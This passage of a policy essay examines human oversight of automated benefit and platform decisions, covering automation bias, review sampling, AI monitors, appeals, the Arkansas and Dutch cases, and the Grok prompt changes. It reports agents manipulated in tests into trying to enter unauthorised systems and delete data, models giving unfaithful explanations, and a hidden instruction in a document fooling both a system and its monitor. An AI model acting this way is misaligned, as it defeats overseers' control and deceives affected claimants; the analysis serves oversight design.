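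Professionals sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes too little. Police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges have regularly overridden recommendations to release defendants. Green reports that this raised detention rates, and that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

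Language models may make the problem worse because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, their fluent explanations make their advice more credible. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers, who accepted 57% of the wrong answers from one version and 90% from a version with a friendly persona. When the workers already knew the answer, the friendly tone reassured them. Even a 57% acceptance rate for wrong answers would be alarming in a benefits office.

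Experience with chatbots may not make reviewers better at catching errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Familiarity with chatbots also lowered accuracy on the wrong answers. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and were worse at spotting even obvious errors when such a tool later went wrong. An agency that tests its reviewers only in their first week will therefore probably overestimate how well they catch errors later.

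### How a review requirement can protect a bad system

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions a machine makes alone, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county argued that the score would have few unintended bad effects because staff were willing to use their own discretion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the understanding that judges would use discretion. If a score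 leads to a bad decision, the agency and the vendor can blame the social worker or the judge.

Green would keep human review, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed review works. It could not start using the algorithm until the justification had gone through public review and approval.

Green's criticism is convincing against a law that merely requires a person somewhere in the process. It is weaker against an agency that measures how many errors its reviewers catch, since that is close to the evidence Green asks for. It also doesn't apply in the same way when officials examine a sample of decisions afterwards, because Green is writing about judgement at the moment of each decision.

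### Evidence that the design matters

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can add something. In the study, people and an AI system checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority view on each sentence.

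The researchers then used people's answers only for the 280 sentences the checker was least confident about. On these, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%, so accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When people saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the checker too much.

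As people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate. By these figures, the design also left about 125 of the checker's roughly 236 mistakes in place, because they were in sentences where its confidence was high and no human judgement replaced its output. An agency that sends people only the doubtful cases still needs random checks on the rest.

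Other evidence points the same way but is thinner. Green acknowledges a study in which staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, but only when the chatbots were accurate. That result doesn't show that the caseworkers could catch the chatbots' mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance.

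Automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). So an agency can probably reduce the bias, but can't use a result from fact-checking to predict how many wrong benefit decisions its own staff would notice.

### What the EU and the Financial Stability Board ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

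These conditions are sensible, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect a reviewer from it, and Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because they are meant to work largely without people. They add that an agent isn't necessarily a high-risk system. The benefits system would count as one because it decides who is eligible, but it is less clear whether an agent that only pays out what another system has awarded would. Article 14, like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses, won't apply until December 2027.

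The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft practices for AI in June 2026. Under the tenth, firms would match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The Board said effective overseers have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested that firms reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, assign monitoring to people who didn't build the system, and investigate reviewers who approve everything. It also suggested requiring human approval or a second authorisation for AI agents' transactions above a certain value.

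The final report appeared on 15 October. It still contains 12 practices, all voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one of the report's case studies, testers at a large life insurer could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The Financial Stability Board strengthened its advice on AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board now describes more intensive oversight as critical for higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that firms should base these triggers on the risks of the particular application.

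The Board also withdrew its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, since a manager who sees an agent as an employee may expect the usual restraints on staff to work on it. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm should therefore review its approval triggers whenever it gives an agent a new tool.

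### The workload

Suppose the benefits agency wants a person to approve all 10,000 daily decisions and allows three minutes for each. That would take 500 hours a day, but 20 reviewers working 7.5 hours each have only 150 hours, or 54 seconds per decision. An official who decides 20 claims a day from scratch spends more than 22 minutes on each. In 54 seconds, a reviewer can read the system's summary but can hardly check it against the payslips. This supports the Bank of England's doubt that people can approve every action an agent takes.

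Hurried review can create more errors than it prevents. Suppose a system gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong. If reviewers stop 20 of the 100 wrong decisions but also overturn 1% of the 9,900 right ones, they prevent 20 errors and create 99.

Officials can instead take a random sample of claims and decide each one again properly. As in the staged tests, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of an error that affects 1% of decisions, because 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 95%. The agency's daily check of 300 is therefore just large enough if officials recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, they detect the error in 0.5% of the claims they check, and the agency needs 598 claims for the same chance of catching it, because 1 − 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is about 95%. At 20 claims per official, that takes 30 officials instead of 15.

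Sampling finds faults, but it doesn't help most of the people affected. A sample of 300 contains about three of the 100 wrong decisions made each day. When officials find one, the agency has to trace the cause and search its past decisions for the same mistake. Until it does, the other affected claimants can only appeal.

Late claims again need their own sample, because a random sample of 299 claims includes only about 12 of them. If the system mishandled one late claim in ten, the random sample would contain no mishandled late claims on 30% of days. A separate sample of 29 late claims would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was mishandled.

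### Keeping the review real

In the daily sample, as in the trial beside staff, the official should decide before seeing the system's answer. The software then shows both decisions, and a second official settles any disagreement. This takes the full 22 minutes per claim, so the agency can't do it for every claim. Where reviewers have less time to approve a decision, the screen can first show them the relevant documents without the system's verdict, as in the most successful version of the DeepMind experiment.

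The agency also needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can measure this by mixing altered copies of old claims, with decisions known to be wrong, into the reviewers' ordinary work. Software removes the copies after review so that no letter or payment goes out. The planted errors should be as subtle as real ones, and reviewers should know that the agency does this but not which claims are planted. If reviewers catch 35 out of 50, their detection rate is about 70%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. At 70%, the agency needs a sample of 427 claims to have the same 95% chance of detecting an error that affects 1% of decisions.

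Managers should not be able to cut reviewers' time when a backlog builds up. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets push people to accept cases routinely instead of scrutinizing them, so the agency should not set reviewers a daily quota of approvals. If claims arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, the agency should let the unexamined claims wait or assign more staff to them.

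Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system without asking a manager. Even with that authority, tired reviewers will approve if approving takes one click and overruling takes a two-page form. The agency can ask for a one-line reason in both cases, and should not count a reviewer's overrulings against them.

Finally, the agency should record how often each reviewer overrules the system, and in which direction. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends analysing these patterns to improve both the system and the review. A target for the overrule rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning decisions at random.

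### Signs that a review has failed

If a reviewer checks 500 decisions a day for 20 working days and the system is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer has seen about 100 errors. A reviewer who overruled none of them is almost certainly not checking properly. When the agency doesn't know the system's error rate, planting errors can help it tell whether reviewers rarely overrule the system because they are careless or because the system is good. If reviewers catch most of the planted errors but rarely overrule the system's real decisions, the system is probably working well.

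A reviewer who approves a 12-page claim in eight seconds hasn't read it, and approvals that speed up towards the end of every shift suggest that the workload is too high. If nearly all overrulings go in one direction, as the judges' decisions to detain did, reviewers may be applying a policy of their own. It is also a bad sign if the agency keeps learning about errors from complaints and newspapers before its reviewers report them.

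Reviewers sometimes notice a problem but have no clear way to raise it. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority found that some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and so had no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions when risks emerged.

If reviewers miss errors because they have too many decisions to check, more training may not help. The agency can give reviewers fewer decisions, redesign the screen or hire more people, and then plant errors again to see whether reviewers catch more of them. If they don't, the agency should stop counting the review as a safeguard and reduce what the system may do on its own.

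### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

A monitoring model can read all 10,000 claims every day and pass suspicious ones to people. The Financial Stability Board's draft accepts AI monitoring in some cases, as long as people and institutions remain accountable. Suppose the model flags 80% of the 100 wrong decisions and 2% of the 9,900 right ones. Officials then examine 278 claims, slightly fewer than in the random sample, and find 80 errors among them instead of three. Even in this favourable example, 71% of the flags are false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

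The calculation also assumes that the monitor doesn't share the system's mistakes. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 errors come from a misreading that both models share. The monitor misses all of these and flags 80% of the other 50, so 60 errors get through. A second monitor with the same misreading would catch about eight of the remaining ten but none of the 50, leaving 52. All three models would agree on those 50 claims, so an agency that took their agreement as confirmation would be more confident in decisions that were still wrong.

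Models can share a misreading because they learned from similar data or come from the same provider. They may also read the same misleading document, so a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter could fool both the system and its monitor. A monitor might also trust the system's account of what it did. *Trusting the Tool* examines a similar risk by testing whether models that audit software for security flaws rely too much on a scanning tool's assurances. It also tries remedies first developed for people, such as making the model commit to a judgement before it sees the tool's result.

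The benefits agency can reduce the overlap by using a monitor from a different provider and withholding the system's verdict and reasons until the monitor has reached its own. Ordinary software can check simple facts, such as whether the income in the decision matches the payslip. The agency should also test the monitor on the planted errors. Officials should keep drawing their random sample from all claims, including those the monitor has cleared, because the cleared claims will include any errors that the two models share.

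## Giving reasons and hearing appeals

The officials' daily checks find only a few of the benefits system's mistakes. Most of the people it wrongly refuses will get their money only if they object, and they can object only if they know what the agency did.

Suppose a cleaner who earns £1,240 a month receives the allowance. In March, a £400 tax refund reaches the cleaner's bank account. The system counts the refund as wages, calculates the month's income as £1,640, which is above the £1,500 limit, and stops the allowance. The cleaner then needs six things, each of little use without the ones before it.

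1. Notice. A letter arrives before the payments stop.
2. Reasons. The letter names the rule, the income the agency counted and the limit.
3. The evidence. The agency encloses the bank statement and marks the entries it counted, so the cleaner can spot the refund.
4. A way to object. A phone call or a note is enough, with no form that takes a lawyer to fill in.
5. A person who can change the result. An official decides the claim afresh and can restore the allowance without asking a manager.
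6. Repair. The agency pays the missing money, covers costs such as a late-rent charge, and corrects the file so that the same thing doesn't happen in April.

US law already requires some of this. Under Medicaid rules, a state must give at least ten days' warning of a cut, and a person who appeals in time keeps the benefit until the hearing, as the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals explained in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). A 1988 statute also forbids agencies to cut someone off because of a computer match without first verifying it and letting the person respond. The Contrarian argues that agencies often comply in form only, sending notices that give the reason as a code nobody can contest and hearing appeals after the harm is done.

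### Arkansas: a cut that nobody could explain

Nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services used to decide how many hours of home care each person in a Medicaid programme for elderly and disabled people would get. In January 2016 the department gave that decision to an algorithm. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions at each visit but could no longer set the hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. The change cut hours for 47% of participants. One was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Her care fell from 46 hours a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).

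Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who sued on Jacobs's behalf, says that nurses could only tell people that the computer had done it. At the trial, Brant Fries, who had invented the algorithm, reviewed Jacobs's assessment and found that the software had put Jacobs in too mild a category. The software company had installed a version that left out diabetes-related problems. Fries later reported that the omission had hurt about 19% of participants, though Fries did not consider it an error. The company did admit a separate coding mistake, which gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong number of hours.

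This algorithm was essentially a flowchart, so its inventor could work through a case by hand once somebody asked, which nobody could do with a learned system.

The judge ordered the department to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the cut in writing. Under the order, notices had to use plain terms, give the reason for the cut, refer to the method, and be as specific about the person's health as reasonably practicable. But the department won on a separate claim about whether its standards were ascertainable, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. Participants were therefore entitled to an explanation even if the formula stayed the same, and the department changed its notices and went back to using the algorithm. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the department had not given the public adequate notice of the rules behind it. The department proposed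 an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

The replacement system, introduced in 2019, failed at an earlier step. Three people who had asked to keep their care during an appeal went without it for two or three months. The department called this a mistake. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers, says the lawyers had warned the state about such cuts more than 20 times. After the Eighth Circuit let the claims against individual officials go ahead, the state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process.

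### What counts as an explanation

In the EU, a person subject to an automated decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave the customer suggested very good credit, so it can't have explained the refusal.

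In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough. It may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets altogether from the person's right to this information, as an Austrian statute generally did.

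Sending trade secrets to a judge is a good compromise because the company no longer decides alone what stays secret. Telling people what would have changed the result is more useful than giving them a formula, but it can mislead. The agency could truthfully tell the cleaner, "With £140 less income you would have kept the allowance," without revealing that the system had failed to recognise a payment as a refund. The cleaner would also have kept the allowance without that mistake, and that is the fact the cleaner can use. The letter therefore has to list what the agency counted, as well as how far the total was over the limit.

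### The reason a model gives for itself

The "actually applied" requirement is hard to meet when a language model makes the decision. If the agency asks the model why it stopped the allowance, the model produces an explanation by predicting words that fit the file and the decision. It has no record of the computation that led to the decision. If the question comes weeks later, a newer version of the model may be explaining a decision that an older version made.

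Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and defended it with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. Newer models in the purchasing experiment also sometimes broke a rule without mentioning it. Reasoning that a model writes before it decides is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, but the reasoning may still omit the real cause.

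The replay described earlier, with one fact changed, is more reliable. Suppose the model's letter gives the cleaner's income as the reason for refusal. The agency lowers the income to £1,200 in a copy of the file and runs it 20 times. If the system grants the allowance 19 times, income was probably the cause. If it still refuses 18 times, either the letter is wrong or there was a second ground for refusal missing from the letter, and the cleaner needs to know in either case.

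American courts have long refused to accept reasons that an agency thinks of after it acts. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's claim that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, because documents showed that he had wanted the question first and looked for a reason later.

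Like a reason that lawyers supply after a decision, an explanation that a model writes after deciding may not be the actual basis for the decision. A court would have trouble noticing this, because judges mostly compare the stated reason with the file. A claimant should therefore be able to ask for the model to be rerun with a fact changed.

The agency can avoid much of this trouble by not asking the model for reasons. When a rule settles the claim, the model only has to read figures from documents, and ordinary software can compare them with the limit and write the letter. The model may still have misread the documents, but the cleaner can check for that against a bank statement. When a refusal depends on a standard, as with late claims, an official makes the decision and should write the reason personally.

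### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Even a truthful reason helps little if the rule behind it is unreasonable and the courts enforce it. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received. A parent who had received €10,000 and made a €200 error could owe the whole €10,000. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the tax office didn't tell the parents why it had stopped their benefits.

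From 2013 the office used a self-learning algorithm to estimate, from dozens of indicators, which applications were likely to contain errors. Staff manually reviewed the riskiest ones. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), states that between March 2016 and October 2018 one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A foreign nationality, combined with other indicators, made a review more likely. The office had added the indicator because of findings from its earlier checks, so the model may have reproduced the inspectors' habits about where to look.

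The authority found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other violations. One of the others did not involve the model; staff investigating organised fraud had looked up applicants' nationality themselves. The authority later added a €3.7 million fine for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews (2022).

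The model therefore helped determine who came under suspicion, while the law and officials determined what happened to them. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, blames all three branches of government. Flawed laws no longer distinguished mistakes from fraud. Officials justified spending on fraud control by the money it would recover, which gave them a reason to find fraud where there was none. The administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but failed to protect people. If the model had ignored nationality, the office would still have ruined parents, though a different and more evenly chosen group.

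Correction was slow at every stage. The data protection authority heard in April 2017 that the office might be misusing nationality, and published its findings in July 2020. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted demands for full repayment for years before ruling in October 2019 that the office could reduce the debt in proportion to the mistake. In December 2020 a first inquiry published its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The government resigned the next month, and families were to get at least €30,000 each, according to DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that three years later some victims had yet to see any effect on their lives. The 2024 inquiry warned that the same patterns were still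 in place and that the scandal could happen again.

### What to record

Poor records have also complicated the Dutch repair effort. When it began, officials widely assumed that the files of letters to parents were incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had never received one. In 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that some 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't entitled to. The ministry replied that it couldn't reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, according to NL Times (2026). If 20,000 parents each got the €30,000 minimum in error, the error cost €600 million. Believing the parents was still probably the better choice, because few people can prove that they never received a letter.

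The benefits agency should be able to replay any decision, which means keeping a record of each one when the system makes it.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| Documents and data as the system received them | Whether the file was wrong or the system misread it |
| Model version, settings and full instructions | Whether the same system gives the same answer again |
| Edition of the rules | Which text applied on that day |
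| Output, with every figure the system extracted | That it counted £400 as wages |
| Each tool the system used, and the result | Whether another database supplied the error |
| Who reviewed the case, what they saw and what they changed | Whether a person really checked it |
| Each letter, with its date and proof of delivery | Whether the claimant had notice |

It is easy to forget to record the results the system got from other databases. If the system used a wrong figure for the cleaner's earnings from a tax database, and that figure has since been corrected, a rerun today would give the right answer and nobody would find the fault.

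Storing the records costs little, because 10,000 claims a day at 2 megabytes each come to about 7 terabytes a year, which fits on one large disk. The contract also has to guarantee that the old model stays available for as long as people can appeal. Because the records contain bank statements and medical letters, the agency should restrict who can open them and delete them once the time for appeals and reopened cases has passed. The Dutch office was fined €2.75 million partly because it had kept data on second nationalities that it didn't need.

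### What a hearing is worth

American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by roughly comparing costs and benefits, a test that comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost federal disability benefits and wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court considered what a person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. It ruled against Eldridge because people on disability benefits, unlike the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, aren't necessarily poor, and because eligibility depends largely on medical reports that an official can judge on paper. A federal court in Arkansas applied the same test in *Elder* and found that one of the claimants had a plausible case for a clearer notice.

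Suppose a hearing costs $150 and cuts the share of wrongful terminations from 5% to 1%, and that each wrongful termination costs the claimant $6,000, or ten months of a $600 allowance. The hearing saves

(0.05 − 0.01) × $6,000 = $240

per case, which is $90 more than it costs. Over 1,000 terminations, the agency spends $150,000 and spares 40 people a loss of $240,000 between them. The hearing breaks even if it lowers the error rate by 2.5 percentage points.

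This calculation assumes that the claimant knows what to argue about. If the letter gives only a code, hearings might lower the error rate only from 5% to 4%, which saves $60 and doesn't cover their cost. The agency could then use these figures to justify abolishing hearings, even though they caught so few errors because its letters didn't explain the decisions.

Groups with very different error rates can also average out to 5%. If the error rate is 32% for the tenth of claimants with irregular income and 2% for everyone else, the average is still 5%. Even a perfect hearing saves only $120 per person in the larger group, but $1,920 per person in the smaller one. The error rate itself is also open to argument. In *Mathews*, the share of decisions reversed on review ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases one counted.

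Some of the omitted factors favour the government. If the agency keeps paying $600 a month during a two-month wait, the 95% of claimants it was right to cut off receive $1,200 each. That averages $1,140 over all cases, far more than the $90 gain. Most of this money is a transfer to people who have little, not a waste of resources, but a finance ministry will still count it, so quick hearings matter to both sides.

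The calculation also omits factors that favour the claimant. Back pay doesn't undo an eviction, and $6,000 doesn't measure what losing 11 hours of care a week meant for Ethel Jacobs. People also value being heard even when they lose. The calculation treats each hearing as affecting one person, but a hearing that exposes a faulty rule could help thousands.

### Errors that appeals don't find

Appeals often fail to expose such a fault. At one point before the Arkansas ruling, 196 people had appealed their cuts and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds, according to De Liban. If those 196 were typical, about 37 of them had lost hours because of the diabetes omission. A hearing officer who compared the notice with the software's category would have found that they matched and would have had no reason to suspect that the category was wrong.

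Most people don't appeal. Suppose the benefits system decides 300,000 claims in a month, and 1,000 people wrongly lose the allowance because they have had a tax refund. If 50 of them (5%) appeal and all win, the other 950 still don't get their money. Each of 25 appeal officers would see about two of these cases that month, which would look like isolated errors. When Arkansas officials discovered the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in internal emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to object, though those people could hardly have appealed against a fault that the department itself hadn't noticed.

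The agency should therefore reopen similar cases itself. Appeal officers record why each appeal succeeded, and if two succeed for the same reason in a month, the agency searches its decision records. Officials select the 3,000 claims that involve a refund and decide them again, which would take 30 officials five days. The agency then pays everyone it owes, without waiting for them to apply. This is better than rerunning all 300,000 claims through the model, because if the model changes 3% of its answers between runs, about 9,000 results would differ by chance.

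This depends on the agency admitting that the cases have something in common. When it won't, a group claim lets a court examine the method once, with expert evidence that no single claimant could afford. De Liban told the court that exposing the error in Jacobs's case had taken hundreds of hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court made such challenges easier in 2017. A group of disabled people said the algorithm had cut their care by an average of 43%, and the court upheld a temporary order against the cuts and ruled that the group didn't have to exhaust the department's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

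However, group claims are slow, and someone has to find a lawyer. KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reports that a disabled woman in Michigan needed a lawyer to overturn a Medicaid refusal, which the lawyer blamed on an IT error. The Dutch inquiry recommended better-funded legal aid and a right to personal contact with the government.

An agency that withdraws an accusation should also notify everyone who received it. The Dutch inquiry found that government bodies had made the harm worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. A flat compensation payment like the Dutch €30,000 is quicker than assessing each loss, but it overpays some people and underpays those who lost a house. The benefits agency could use its records to pay back the allowance with interest at once, and assess only the larger losses individually.

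The agency's founding Act should guarantee that back payment. Americans who sue over lost Medicaid benefits can usually win only a change in future practice, because of state immunity. That remedy would leave the cleaner with the rent arrears.

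## Checking the people who own or can alter the system

All the benefits agency's safeguards, including the guarantee of back payment, depend on the system running on the instructions the agency approved. The minister's adviser who wanted to hold back claims from three towns needed to add only one sentence to those instructions. A well-trained model might refuse to follow it, but whoever controls the model's training can train it to comply.

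In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that a programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". Kolt quotes the remark and argues that programmers are now ceding some of this authority to AI agents. Agents do choose their individual steps, but the company that owns an agent can still retrain it, rewrite its instructions or switch it off.

### Who can change what

A learned system's answer depends on its weights (the numbers set during training), its instructions (the text it reads before each case, often called a system prompt) and the data it looks up. At the benefits agency, different people control each of these.

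| Who | What they can change | Why nobody might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The weights, and which version of the model answers | The agency sees only the output |
| The agency's managers | The instructions, tools and payment caps | The change looks like routine maintenance |
| Minister | Who runs the agency, and its budget | A spoken request leaves no record |
| Contractor that hosts the system | The software that feeds documents to the model, and the logs | The contractor can edit the record of its own change |
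| Staff | Individual claimants' files | One altered file is lost among 10,000 |

Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, points out that German authorities run AI mostly on American platforms. These fall under the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. Huck argues that this endangers the state's ability to reconstruct the grounds for its decisions. Dependence on these platforms is more worrying than the Act itself, because reading a log doesn't alter it, but a state that doesn't hold its own logs can't prove that nobody has changed them. The criminal inquiry into the agency that built Albania's Diella suggests that it isn't enough for the state to run everything itself, either.

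On a social network, one company often both provides and deploys the AI systems that rank posts, remove some of them and answer users' questions, and no parliament gave it a mandate. Suppose 100 million people each see 50 posts a day, and an engineer raises the share of posts about one politician from 2% to 3%. Each user sees one extra post about the politician every two days, which nobody would notice, but together those posts get 50 million extra views a day.

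### The changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network X, often in public replies. In February 2025 it briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's instructions again, and it began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. IT-Online reports xAI's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's internal policies. Neowin's *criticism leads xai to open source grok system prompts* adds that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI didn't identify them. Grok also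 questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xai reverses groks prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covered those answers, xAI had not said whether the same change had caused them.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It did publish prompts, which was more openness than most AI companies offered.

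Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed instructions telling Grok, among other things, that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But the programmer Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this wording did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use. Until a company does that, readers can't know whether the model receives the same prompts the company publishes.

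In another problem that July, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion, although nobody had made an unauthorised change. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for the views of the company or Musk. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If the explanation is right, an owner's views can influence a model without anybody ordering it, and a review of prompt changes would have found nothing suspicious.

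xAI may have described all these incidents accurately, but nobody outside the company could check. Its review process before May was also only a rule for staff, which at least one person was able to ignore. It would have been an external limit if the software had refused to load a prompt without a second person's approval.

### Public rules for private control of information

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 gives users rights against platforms and lets regulators inspect them. If a platform removes a post, it must tell the user which law or rule the post broke, what facts it relied on, and whether it used automated tools. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can then go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. That body's decisions don't bind the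 platform, so the user may still have to go to court.

The same rights apply when a platform makes a post less visible for breaking its rules. They don't help against a general change in ranking like the engineer's, because the platform has not accused anyone of breaking its rules and sends no notice. For such changes, the DSA relies on further duties for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, both every year and before launching a feature that could seriously change those risks. They must then reduce the risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give qualified researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

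The Commission has begun to use these powers. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the first three fines. The later results are reported in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* and in EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) and *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026).

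| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Misleading "verified" badges, poor advertising records, obstacles for researchers | €120 million fine |
| May 2026 | Temu | Illegal products | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Poor assessment and control of risks from illegal goods | €550 million fine |
| November 2026 | TikTok | A feed that keeps showing similar, possibly harmful videos | Preliminary finding |
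| November 2026 | Meta | Complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram | Commission accepted Meta's commitments |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements, including AI-made impersonations | Preliminary finding |

The AliExpress case is closest to the problem of hidden ranking. The Commission found that the company had overstated how well its detection and removal systems worked and had not properly considered how its recommendations could make illegal goods more visible. The TikTok finding would go further if it becomes final, because it concerns the design of the ranking itself.

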